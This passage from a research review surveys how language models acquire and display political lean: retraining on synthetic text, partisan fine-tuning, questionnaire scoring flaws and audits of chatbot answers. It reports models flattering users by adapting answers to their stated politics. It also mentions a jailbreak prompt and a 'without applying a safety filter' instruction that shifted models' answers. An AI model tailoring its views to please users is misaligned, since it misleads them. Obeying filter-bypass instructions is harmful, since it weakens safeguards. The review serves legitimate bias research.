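The researchers began with 1,518 American news articles from 2012 to 2018, 506 each from left-leaning, centre and right-leaning outlets. They trained GPT-2 on these articles, had it write 1,518 synthetic ones, trained the next model on the synthetic articles alone, and repeated this for ten generations. To produce an article, the model received the headline and then successive 64-token blocks of the original, and continued each for another 64 tokens. A separate classifier, trained on other articles from the same collection, labelled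 the results as left, centre or right. Its F1 score on real news, which combines precision and recall, was 0.92 out of 1.

GPT-2 leaned right on this measure before any retraining. Given the balanced set, it generated articles that were 46.8% right-leaning, 47.9% centrist and only about 5% left-leaning. Training on the balanced real articles raised the right-leaning share to 53.7%, which peaked at 67.6% in the sixth generation before levelling off. The centrist share held at about 35% throughout retraining, so the right-leaning gains came from the left-leaning share.

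In one NBC News article, about why Trump would find it hard to soften his position on immigration, "undocumented immigrants" became "illegal immigrants" from the first retrained model onwards. By the fourth generation, the article praised Trump as "a man of action" and attributed his travel ban to Barack Obama. By the tenth, it was mostly the words "the president" repeated, but the classifier still rated it as probably right-leaning.

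That last rating shows a weakness in the measurements. The classifier was trained on coherent news articles, so it is unclear what its labels mean on text this broken. The earlier generations are better evidence because their text was more readable.

Some of the amplification may come from the way Wang and colleagues generated the articles. They used deterministic generation, which involves no random sampling, so that others could reproduce the results. Always taking the most likely answer can turn a modest preference into an absolute one, as in the earlier example of a 70–30 split, so random sampling might have produced less amplification. The rightward direction is also specific to this model and this task, and gives no reason to expect that a modern chatbot, which typically starts on the left, would drift right.

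### Separating amplification from model collapse

Repeated training on synthetic text also causes model collapse, in which a model loses rare words and ideas and eventually writes repetitive nonsense. One cause is sampling error. Any finite set of synthetic articles will miss some unusual ones, and the next model can't learn what is missing. Wang and colleagues argue from three kinds of evidence that political amplification is a separate process.

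Their theoretical argument is that bias can grow even with unlimited data, when the change to the model's parameters that best reduces prediction errors also pushes the model further along its existing bias. To illustrate this, they ran a simulation with numbers between 0 and 1 in place of articles. A first distribution, skewed towards high numbers, stood for biased pretraining. They then fitted a model to 100,000 numbers from a balanced distribution, but gave extra weight to those that were likely under the first distribution. In each later round, they fitted a new model to the previous one's output, weighted in the same way. The fitted distribution settled around 0.6 and grew narrower with every round, although the samples were large enough to make sampling error negligible. It stayed balanced when they repeated the simulation without the extra weighting.

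The result follows directly from the weighting. If the weight of each number x is its probability density f(x) under the current model, then with a large sample each round gives

f_next(x) ∝ f(x)²

This is the same operation as setting the temperature to 0.5, applied repeatedly. The simulation proves that amplification doesn't require sampling error, but it assumes that each model gives extra weight to the outputs it already produces most often. It cannot show whether ordinary training on text works that way.

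Their evidence from inside the model comes from 66 retrained versions of GPT-2. For each of 9,216 neurons, which are units in the network, they checked whether changes in its weights between generations correlated with changes in political lean or text quality. They linked 3,243 neurons to lean and 1,033 to quality, with 389 linked to both. Two unrelated groups of those sizes would share about 364 neurons by chance, so the overlap is consistent with the claim that lean and quality change through separate processes. But 9,216 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce about 460 false positives even if no neuron mattered, and they did not alter the neurons to see whether lean or quality changed. When they repeated the test with activations instead of weights, they linked 3,062 neurons to lean but only two to quality. Chance alone should produce far more than two, which casts some doubt on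 the test.

Wang and colleagues also tested three remedies. "Overfitting" meant training five times as long on each set, so the model copied it more closely. This slowed the drift at first but failed in later generations, and the text deteriorated even faster. "Preservation" mixed a random 10% of the real articles into every round, and "accumulation" kept all the earlier training sets. Both largely prevented collapse and stopped the drift, ending with right-leaning shares of 41.9% and 42.7%, lower than GPT-2's share before any retraining. In the first version of the paper, Wang and colleagues concluded that these two methods worked against both problems.

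They later added an experiment that changed this conclusion. They trained GPT-2 on 1,518 centrist articles and applied preservation again. The text stayed readable, but the centrist share rose from 72.9% to 88.2% over ten generations. In the published version (2025), they state that amplification persists even without collapse.

That use of the word is questionable, at least as defined here. Every real article in this experiment was centrist, including the 10% that the researchers put back each time. An output that is 88.2% centrist is still less one-sided than those articles, so the models may just have been becoming more like them. The experiment does show that real text keeps a model balanced only if the text itself is balanced.

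Research from 2026 on synthetic text has mostly measured non-political biases. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) retrained a small Qwen model on professional biographies it had written itself. They measured gender stereotypes, a broader index of social bias, and the difference in how often the model recognised men's and women's professions, none of which concerns political opinion.

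When the model continued the openings of real biographies, its profession gap score rose from 13.2 to 15.8 after one round and 19.4 after five. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, barely changed in the first round (42.1% to 42.0%), which supports the claim that bias can grow before scores on ordinary tests fall. But MMLU had dropped to 35.5% by the third round, so the rise in bias gave only a brief warning. When the biographies were generated in a different way, the gap rose to 18.8 in the second round and was back to 13.5 by the fifth. The share of stereotyped choices on a separate test showed no steady trend in either case.

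*Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* (2025) likewise studies gender, over three generations of text from a small Google model. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, measured skills instead of opinions, and found that training on synthetic exercises improved a model's strong skills and worsened some of its weak ones. This is only an analogy for a majority view crowding out a minority one. The direct evidence of political drift over generations still comes from GPT-2, a 2019 model.

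### Fine-tuning on small partisan sets

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a small, specialised set of examples. It shifts a model's political lean with much less computation than extra pretraining. In *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on a single graphics processor, adjusting only a small set of added weights. They took right-leaning text from Truth Social, Trump's social network, and left-leaning text from Democratic forums on Reddit.

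Training on raw posts had little effect on the model's Political Compass scores. The researchers had more success after a larger Llama model selected the clearest posts and wrote an instruction for each that the post could answer. This produced 9,000 right-leaning and 11,000 left-leaning examples. The larger model also wrote pairs of answers, one to imitate and one to avoid. This was a smaller set, with 2,800 right-leaning and 2,300 left-leaning pairs. In one right-leaning pair, the preferred answer on finding reliable sources recommends the Heritage Foundation and Fox News, and the rejected one recommends the New York Times and the BBC.

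Training on the pairs moved the models in the intended direction and produced more coherent answers than training on the social media posts did. The formula for post-training predicts the shift, because Agiza and colleagues set β to 0.1, low enough for even a modest majority of raters to move a model a long way, and every comparison in their data favoured the same side.

The failure of raw posts seems to conflict with the experiment on Chinese state media, in which unaltered news articles were enough to change Llama 2's answers. The results may differ because of how they were measured. The state media experiment compared pairs of answers, which can reveal a slight change of tone, while the Political Compass Test detects a change only when the model's agreement with a statement changes. Feng's small average shifts fit this explanation.

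Other researchers have shifted models' political leanings with both larger and smaller datasets. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) describes RightWingGPT, a model fine-tuned on 31,848 pieces of text through OpenAI's public service. It also describes a left-wing counterpart and a "DepolarizingGPT" that scored closer to the centre on average, so fine-tuning can also reduce a political lean. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) reports political shifts from only two to three dozen instruction pairs.

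A political lean taught on one subject can also spread to others, as Chen, He and colleagues found in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (2024). The most detailed test is *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026). It used 200 economics questions, each with a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer in dry academic prose. The answers named no parties or politicians and passed OpenAI's screening of fine-tuning data. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 separately on each set of answers, then asked about crime, the environment, social values and other subjects not in the training set. GPT-4.1 itself scored the resulting models' answers from 0 (right) to 1 (left).

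Across these other subjects, the right-leaning copy moved 0.19 to the right and the left-leaning copy moved 0.17 to the left. Judges from other model families gave almost the same pattern. Training on fifty answers to workplace questions, written in the style of a diversity consultant, shifted the model 0.15 to the left. The copy trained on balanced economics was to the right of the original GPT-4.1, so text that looks neutral to its writers can still move a model that already leans one way.

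To see how much of this came from training, Graham and colleagues also showed the unmodified model five of the training answers in its instructions. This reproduced most of the shift on economics. On other subjects, it usually moved the model's answers in the same direction but had a smaller effect.

Some of the shift is probably shallow. When the researchers asked about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork, the copy trained on right-leaning economics chose "right", "clockwise" or "starboard" more often, and the left-leaning copy chose them less often. On a survey-based benchmark from other researchers, the score moved only from 0.05 to 0.01 after right-leaning training and to 0.07 after left-leaning training. Fine-tuning may also have made the model less restrained in general. On a 0-to-1 scale of extremity, the right-leaning copy's score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on questions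 inviting far-right answers, but also from 0.11 to 0.31 on questions inviting far-left ones.

In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one copy of a Qwen model to name teams from the American South as its favourites and another to name teams from the coasts, with about 100 examples each. Both copies became more supportive of gun rights and of abortion, although the Southern copy was expected to become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal. Both sometimes rated their support for gay marriage at 1 out of 9, but when Terry asked the Southern copy to explain this, one of its replies called marriage equality a basic human right. The training had probably made the answers less stable without giving either copy a political position. A researcher who tested only one copy on a few questions could easily have mistaken this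 instability for a political lean.

It is not known why so few examples can have such a broad effect. The model may already contain a general representation of how partisans write, which fine-tuning only has to shift. Tam's experiment on Llama's activations fits this idea, but it involved no retraining, so it does not show that fine-tuning works the same way.

The effect also depends on the model and on what else is in the training set. The same economics answers moved Gemma 3, a smaller open model from Google, only 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. When Graham and colleagues mixed the answers for GPT-4.1 with an equal amount of ordinary assistant data, the left-leaning copy kept about half of its shift, and the right-leaning copy kept a clear shift in only two of ten subject areas. Political material makes up a far smaller share of real post-training sets, such as those for Olmo 3,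 and nobody has yet tested how far a model moves when slanted examples are that scarce.

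## Political questionnaires given to models

The retraining experiments mostly used the Political Compass Test to measure political lean, and much of the research on finished chatbots uses it too. The test's 62 statements, such as "all authority should be questioned", cover topics from the economy to religion and sex. Respondents choose "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The test's website converts the answers into numbers and adds them up to give an economic score and a social score. Negative scores mean left-wing on the economic scale and libertarian on the social one.

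To give the test to a model, a researcher puts one statement at a time into a prompt, along with the four options and usually an instruction to pick one. The researcher then either finds the chosen option in the model's reply or reads the probability the model assigns to each option. With other questionnaires, researchers can compare the model's answers with those of real people. Voting advice applications, such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat and Switzerland's Smartvote, show which parties or politicians gave answers similar to the model's. Opinion polls can show whether its answers are closer to those of Democrats or Republicans.

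### The left-libertarian finding

The best-known early results come from models that have since been replaced. In 2023, Hartmann and colleagues placed ChatGPT in the left-libertarian quadrant of the Political Compass, and Santurkar and colleagues found that leading models' answers to American polls resembled those of educated liberals more than those of the general public. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) summarises both studies. Motoki and colleagues compared ChatGPT's ordinary answers with those it gave when impersonating party supporters. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ordinary answers had a correlation of 0.957 with the Democrat answers and −0.118 with the Republican ones. In 2024, Rozado gave eleven tests to 24 models, and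 most of the answers were left of centre, according to *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026).

Larger studies also found a lean to the left. *Unpacking Political Bias in Large Language Models* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested 43 models from the US, China, Europe and the Middle East on 32 questions from American surveys. Most leaned towards the Democrats, and more strongly on divisive topics such as abortion and immigration. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) had models answer the Political Compass Test as 200,000 different fictional people, and most of the results still fell in the left-libertarian quadrant.

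A model's size also seems to affect its answers. *Large Means Left* (2025) found that larger models' answers on the Wahl-O-Mat aligned more closely with left-wing German parties. *Assessing Political Bias in Large Language Models* (Rettenberger, Reischl and Schutera, 2024) had reported that smaller models often gave neutral answers. But a neutral score doesn't necessarily mean that a model's positions are moderate.

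### Why random answers look moderate

The Political Compass website does not publish its scoring formula. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) reconstructed it in *Navigating the digital spectrum* by submitting 372 complete sets of random answers and recording the scores. They fitted a formula to 322 of the sets, and it predicted the scores of the other 50 with a typical error of about 0.003 points.

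Eighteen statements affect only the economic score and 43 affect only the social score. One, about preventing monopolies, affects neither. Both scales are 20 points wide, so each economic statement counts for more on average. Switching from one extreme answer to the other moves the economic score by an average of 1.11 points and the social score by 0.47. Random answers therefore make the economic score vary more, with a standard deviation of about 2.0 points compared with 1.2 for the social score.

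For each scored statement, two of the four options move the score one way and two move it the other way. If a model picks at random, these effects cancel out over many runs and its average score is (0, 0), the same score a person with carefully balanced views would get.

Fixed answering habits can be more misleading. A model that always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", scores 0 on the economic axis but lands 4.36 points from the centre on the social axis, because agreeing counts in one social direction for 31 statements and in the other for only 12. Debevc and colleagues report that this habit makes a model look authoritarian. Törnberg and Schimmel, who classified the statements by hand, found that agreement usually counts as right-wing, which would make constant disagreement look libertarian. The two papers appear to contradict each other on the direction, although both find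 the test unbalanced.

Debevc and colleagues repeated the test with the order of the options and their letters reversed, so that a preference for the first option or for the letter A would average out to the centre. The reversal does not cancel out a habit of agreeing with everything.

A score near the centre doesn't always mean moderate answers. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model tested, scored near the centre but chose one of the two extreme options on 79% of economic statements. Half of its answers pointed left and half pointed right, as expected if the answers don't depend on what the statements mean. When told to be a centrist, the much larger Gemma 3 27B came closer to moderation in the ordinary sense. Its share of extreme answers on economic statements fell from 61% to 21%, though 64% of its answers still pointed left. The apparent neutrality of small models on the Wahl-O-Mat may likewise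 be mostly noise, though that test has its own scoring.

### Which design choices move the score

Debevc and colleagues tested eight models, four sizes each of Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, in 14 languages. They varied the wording of the instructions, the introduction, the order and labelling of the options, and the numerical precision of the model's weights. Testing every combination would have taken too much computation, so they chose 300 for each model, precision level and political role using Latin hypercube sampling, which covers the possible values of each factor evenly. For each statement, they calculated an expected score from the model's probabilities for the four options.

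The larger models leaned left-libertarian on average. Gemma 3 27B's most likely answer was left-leaning on 71% of economic statements and libertarian on 70% of social ones. The figures for Qwen 3 32B were 67% and 69%. The social percentages give equal weight to statements where agreement is libertarian and statements where disagreement is, so a tendency to agree or disagree regardless of content can't explain them. These models still answered against their general lean about three times in ten.

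Language was one of the most influential factors, often shifting a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points. The shifts were not consistently larger in languages with less text online. The wording of the instructions and the format of the options also mattered, while numerical precision had little effect on the larger models. These shifts are small on a 20-point scale, but large enough to change the ranking of two similar models.

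A one-sentence instruction to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter" had a much larger effect. In English conversations, it moved the social score towards authoritarianism in all 12 model set-ups, by 0.59 to 3.12 points. Agreement with a statement about racial superiority rose by an average of 1.32 steps on the four-step answer scale. The instruction may simply have made the models more likely to agree with any statement that followed.

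Scores also depend on how the answers are collected. Always taking the most likely option removes random variation between runs, but it made the scores more sensitive to small changes in the prompt. Turning on Qwen's reasoning mode, in which the model writes out its thinking before answering, moved its economic score 0.33 points further left on average. Some of this shift may come from other settings that differed between the two modes.

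Political roles had by far the largest effect. Gemma 3 12B had an economic score of −2.73 with no role, −7.42 as a Marxist and 6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire economics. The models were worse at playing a left-wing authoritarian. When the smallest model is excluded, 74% of their economic answers in this role leaned left, but only 48% of their social answers leaned authoritarian. Outright refusals were too rare to explain this.

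### Forced choices and free answers

A more basic objection is that the test makes models take positions they would not otherwise take. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found that 10 of 12 earlier studies using the test had pushed models to pick an option. When they gave ten models the same statements and options without pushing them to choose, three of the four GPT models never gave a valid answer, and the fourth gave only one. Even the most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, failed to pick an option about a quarter of the time.

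The researchers read 100 of the invalid replies. Of these, 95 included a statement that the model could not express an opinion, 63 gave arguments for both sides, and 22 argued for only one side. Only six were refusals to answer at all. Most of the 100 replies were attempts at balance, which the test cannot record.

Röttger and colleagues then tried increasingly forceful prompts, including one claiming that the user would lose their job if the model did not answer. GPT-4 still gave almost no valid answers. GPT-3.5 mostly gave valid ones, but its score depended on the wording. It scored (−3.2, −4.4) when asked to "state" its opinion and (−1.5, −1.9) when asked how it "perceives" the statements. Across ten rewordings, its answers to 23 of the 62 statements were contradictory. Every version still placed it in the left-libertarian quadrant, so the experiment casts much more doubt on its exact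 position than on the direction of its lean. The models' positions changed again when they could answer without choosing from set options.

The objection also applies to the newest studies. In their main test, Debevc and colleagues considered only the probabilities of the four permitted options, so a model that would almost certainly have replied "I don't have political opinions" still received a score based on whatever small probability it gave to those options. When a model did not answer, Yang and colleagues used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions. This raised Llama 3.1 70B's response rate from 49% to 98%. The final answers closely resembled those from the original prompt, but this comparison can't show what the models would have written on the questions they had avoided.

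Instability also varies by subject. Alali and colleagues asked nine models about 24 mostly international issues, such as Kashmir and the Gulf states' treatment of workers, using five kinds of prompt. In 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, the model's position never changed. Changing the language of the question was the most effective way to shift a model's position. When the countries in a dispute spoke different languages, models tended to favour the country whose language was used in the question.

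Role-play is one alternative to fixed options. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) put eight models through 20 unfolding situations, such as a dispute over forming a union, and used other models to score the replies from −100 (right) to 100 (left). Seven models averaged between 25 and 39. Grok averaged −8, too close to zero to count as a clear lean. However, the judges gave a deliberately balanced reply about 15, so zero was not the neutral point and the seven models leaned less than their scores suggest. The models also took firmer positions than when asked directly, but the scenarios pushed them to do so by asking for their "non-negotiables". Audits of ordinary written answers avoid much of this pressure.

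### Answers tailored to the presumed auditor

Models often adapt their answers to please the user, a tendency called sycophancy. Törnberg and Schimmel tested whether it affects how models answer political questionnaires. They asked six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer the Political Compass Test, 25 questions from another political quiz, and 1,540 poll questions that Democrats and Republicans had already answered. They then repeated the test, the quiz questions and the 500 most partisan poll questions, adding a sentence about who was asking.

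When the prompt didn't state the asker's politics, all six models leaned left on every questionnaire. On the 500 partisan questions, their answers were closer to the Democrats' on 70% to 77%. That share fell to between 14% and 43% when the prompt said the asker was a conservative Republican, and rose to between 85% and 93% when it said the asker was a progressive Democrat. By the researchers' main measure, which compares the full spread of answers, the shift to the right was about eight times as large as the shift to the left. The models had less room to move left, so the ratio doesn't mean that their tendency to accommodate conservatives is eight times as strong.

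Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that models assume an unidentified questioner leans left. When asked to describe the likely questioner, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic 94% of the time. When asked which answer this person wanted to hear on the 30 most partisan questions, they picked the Democratic one 75% of the time and the Republican one 11% of the time.

The experiment clearly shows that models adapt to the user's stated politics. It is weaker evidence that the default lean comes from flattering an imagined academic, because a model that leans left for other reasons might also assume that the asker wants a left-wing answer. The researchers point out that the models furthest to the left moved furthest to the right for a conservative user, with a correlation of 0.80. But this covers only six models, and a model that starts further left has further to move to match a conservative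 user.

The researchers' small test with non-partisan askers is more informative. Answers moved to the right by about 0.03 on their scale when the asker was an "ordinary American" or a retiree, compared with 0.47 for a conservative Republican. They barely moved for a civics student. If the models leaned left mainly because they assumed the asker was an academic, these askers should have reduced the lean much more. The lean therefore seems to be the models' usual response to people who don't reveal their politics, though it is a poor guide to what a conservative user will see.

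### Questionnaires and referendums

Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, tested whether a questionnaire predicts how models vote on actual proposals. He gave 66 models the Smartvote questionnaire and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the Swiss parliament. He then gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 national referendums held between 2021 and 2026 and asked them to vote yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time in the main German version, which left eight models.

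On Smartvote, the models generally agreed most with left-wing parties and less with parties further to the right. On the referendums, most models were closest to centrist or centre-right parties. From Smartvote to the referendums, average agreement fell by 37 percentage points with the Social Democrats but by only 6 with the centre-right FDP. A model's position on Smartvote did not predict which side it favoured in the referendums.

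Part of the change may come from caution. Grok voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral on 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Left-wing parties more often recommend change, so a model that tends to vote no will match their positions less often, whatever its political leaning.

The contrast between "principle" and "practice" is less clear than the title suggests, because Smartvote also includes questions about specific policies, such as a minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. The two tests also cover different proposals, and Smartvote has four answer options while the referendums have two. Barmettler argues that the number of options can't explain the change in direction, but he acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the number of options from a real change in behaviour.

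Memorisation is another possible explanation. GPT-5.4 matched the popular result in 97.9% of votes, many of which were probably covered in its training data. A model that had memorised the results would tend to agree with the parties that usually win, which in Switzerland are often in the centre. Matches with the popular result did not fall significantly for votes held after a model's release, but the two models with published figures had only eight such votes each. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026), which also used concrete votes, still found a centre-left tendency on Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish motions.

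### Drift between versions

A score may also go out of date when a company updates its model. In *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?* (2024), GPT-3.5 scored (−6.59, −6.07) on the Political Compass and GPT-4 scored (−5.40, −4.73). *"Turning right"?* ran more than 3,000 tests on several versions of ChatGPT and likewise found that newer versions had moved to the right but were still left-libertarian.

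GPT-4 scored 1.2 points to the right of GPT-3.5 on economics and 1.3 points higher on the social axis, but changes this small are hard to interpret. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, changing a few words in the prompt moved GPT-3.5 by 1.7 and 2.5 points. All of its scores in that experiment were also much closer to the centre than the (−6.59, −6.07) in the other study, although the two studies may have used different versions of the model. Repeating the same prompt thousands of times reduces random noise, but it can't show whether the gap between the two models would be the same with another prompt.

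*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) makes a similar criticism of earlier research on changes in model behaviour. None of the studies it reviews states the smallest change its method could reliably detect. Barmettler acknowledges this limit. In six of 12 pairs, the newer model was further left than the older one, and in the other six it was further right. But if newer models tended to move in one direction three times out of four, a test with 12 pairs would have only about a 39% chance of detecting it.

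Over shorter periods, some chatbots look fairly stable. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) had chatbots with web search repeatedly score the same presidential actions in the weeks before the November 2026 midterm elections. After 25 days, the Gemini and Claude models' scores had changed by an average of 0.46 to 0.62 points, less than the 0.67 to 0.88 points by which they differed from other chatbots' scores on the same day.

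An update can also change how a model treats different users. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested Grok 3 in February and Grok 4.3 in July with the same conversations about abortion. The newer version no longer adapted its answers to liberal users but still adapted them to conservative ones. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that Gemma 3 responded more strongly than Gemma 2 to a user's stated ideology. A questionnaire that never mentions the user's politics would miss both changes. Researchers can't test what a chatbot answered last year, so the Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends testing models daily or weekly.

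### From questionnaire scores to moderation

A questionnaire score would matter more for content moderation if it predicted which posts a model flags. Debevc and colleagues tested part of this link by giving their eight models 13,320 posts from the dataset that Feng and colleagues had used. The posts were about ten groups of people, and half the posts about each group were hateful. The models judged the posts without a political role and in each of five roles, including left-wing and right-wing ones.

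The roles that had changed questionnaire scores by several points had a modest effect on hate speech detection. Across political roles and their wordings, the average probability of the label "hateful" had a standard deviation of at most 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across wordings of the instructions, the standard deviation was 0.06 to 0.10 for every model except the smallest. With no role, the models were best at detecting hate against LGBTQ+ people, with an average AUC of 0.69, and worst at detecting hate against women, with an average of 0.57. AUC is the chance of rating a random hateful post above a random harmless one, and guessing gives 0.50.

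A shift of 0.13 could still change many decisions on a platform that removes posts above a fixed threshold. The measure also averages over all ten groups, so it would miss a role that made a model stricter about posts on Christians and more lenient about posts on Muslims. Feng's partisan models differed in a similar way. The published results by group cover only models without a role, so they don't show whether political roles produce this pattern.

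A questionnaire can therefore support a limited claim, such as that one model answers to the left of another across many wordings, languages and option orders. Larger models' answers have stayed left-libertarian under most such variations, though their exact coordinates have changed. A score near zero is evidence of moderation only if the individual answers are consistent. A score also cannot show how a model will answer a user who reveals their politics, or whether it will judge two parties' posts by the same standard.

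## Audits of what chatbots write about politics

In an audit of written answers, auditors ask a chatbot for the kind of text its users request, such as an answer to a policy question or a draft of an opinion piece. Members of the public, a journalist or another language model then judge which side the text favours. This avoids the forced choices of questionnaires, but someone has to decide what counts as a slanted answer, and the method differs among the main audits.

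### Ratings by the American public

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked ordinary Americans to judge the political slant of chatbot answers. According to Harrison's *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (2025), they put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, all on the market by May 2025. More than 10,000 people compared the answers without knowing which model had written them. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) counts 180,126 evaluations, or about 18 per person.

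On 18 of the 30 questions, both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, although Republicans saw a stronger slant. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. Models from xAI, Elon Musk's company, had the second largest. The average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. An Alibaba model wrote in favour of abolition on the grounds that human life is always valuable, and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. Raters saw this answer as left-leaning. A Google model gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that the states remain divided, and raters scored its answer as neutral.

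In his essay *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a later round that covered major models released by late summer 2025. Grok, xAI's chatbot, now scored furthest to the left, and every model except Google's Gemini had a noticeable left-leaning score. Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three of the five models, so the result can't come only from Republicans who regard any disagreement as left-wing.

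The score is still an average of opinions, so the centre depends on who the raters are. A sample with more Republicans would have placed the same answers further left. Raters may also fail to notice when an answer omits an argument they have never heard. Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* reports that the three researchers, replying to a statement from OpenAI, said they were measuring what users perceive, not what companies intend.

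Westwood and his co-authors also told the models to take a neutral stance. Raters saw less slant in the new answers, found them better and said they were more likely to trust them. According to the Polarization Research Lab, the drop in perceived slant was especially clear among Republicans. The new answers more often used words such as "balance" and "complex" and phrases such as "careful consideration".

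A one-line instruction can therefore reduce the slant that users see, without any retraining. But a rating of overall slant doesn't distinguish between a model that adds the missing arguments, as the Google model did on the death penalty, and one that makes the same arguments in cautious language. Hall also warns that an answer people regard as neutral may be factually wrong.

### The Washington Post's 30-word test

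In June 2026 the Washington Post put political questions to six models, and a reporter marked whether each answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* gives the share of answers in each category for all six models, and The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the versions tested. One of the six models, Arya, comes from Gab, a right-wing social media platform that advertises it as conservative.

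| Model | Left-leaning arguments only | Both sides | Right-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 23% | 7% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 47% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 93% | 0% |

These shares are all consistent with 30 answers per model, which helps to settle some conflicting claims in the press. For Arya, 50% and 3% correspond to 15 answers with left-leaning arguments and one with right-leaning arguments, although The Decoder reports a ratio of twelve to one. Mediaite ranks Grok with Gemini as by far the most balanced, but Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026), which labels the Grok figures explicitly, shows that only 27% of Grok's answers, or eight out of 30, gave both sides. Grok looked balanced only because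 its one-sided answers split almost evenly, with 12 to the left and 10 to the right.

That split is also too close to support the several headlines that said Grok leans left. A fair coin tossed 22 times would give a split at least that uneven about 83% of the time. GPT-5.5 gave 24 left-only answers and one right-only answer, which is too uneven to be chance.

The Post's results may, however, owe a lot to its instructions. It asked for writing at about the level of a 14-year-old and limited answers to 30 words, which can force a model to pick a single argument. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a replication with two of the models. The results were similar to the originals when the Post's instructions were used. The restrictions were then removed step by step.

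| Condition | GPT-5.5: left only | Claude Opus 4.8: left only |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43% |
| No word limit | 62% | 17% |
| No instructions on length or style | 34% | 9% |
| Also without "fringe" questions | 16% | 0% |

One instruction to the model was not to give "the essay" a title. The author suspects that the word "essay" encouraged one-sided argument, but the tests of single sentences were too small to confirm this.

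The last row needs more caution because it covers only some of the questions. The author kept those on which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This excluded a question about conquering other countries for their resources, which most Republicans also oppose. The published percentages are consistent with 19 remaining questions, each answered five times. On the 11 excluded questions, about 65% of GPT-5.5's answers must have given only left-leaning arguments. Excluding the conquest question is reasonable, but the 30% cut-off is a judgment about which disagreements count, and a different cut-off would have produced a different figure.

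The replication also showed that presenting both sides is a weak test of balance. When AI judges looked for any preference in GPT-5.5's answers to the remaining questions, they found that 73% favoured the left at least somewhat, although 81% gave arguments from both sides. Only 10.5% took a solidly left-wing position overall. For Claude Opus 4.8, 81% of answers expressed no partisan preference and 16% were centre-left. The Post's method exaggerated how often the models omit conservative arguments, and would also have failed to detect bias in a model that lists both sides and then recommends the left's policy.

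### Writing tasks before the Swedish election

In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) tested six models on open-ended writing tasks. Before Sweden's parliamentary election on 13 September 2026, they took 97 proposals from three voting advice websites and added ten of their own. They combined each proposal with 77 writing tasks, including speeches, letters to the editor and LinkedIn posts. They wrote three versions of each combination, one neutral, one calling the proposal a good idea and one calling it a bad idea. This made 107 × 77 × 3 = 24,717 prompts per model, or 148,302 in total.

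The researchers collected the texts between 30 July and 12 August from Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Large 2512, Grok 4.3 and a version of OpenAI's chat model dated May 2026. They used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify each text on a five-step scale, and converted the classifications to scores from 2 (only arguments for the proposal) to −2 (only arguments against). They compared the average scores for neutral prompts with the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties.

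OpenAI's model mostly wrote balanced texts on 77 of the 107 proposals. Grok did so on only nine, and mostly wrote purely supportive texts on 50. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had similar profiles. When asked to argue for a proposal, the six models complied in 83% to 93% of cases, and when asked to argue against one, they complied in at least 97%.

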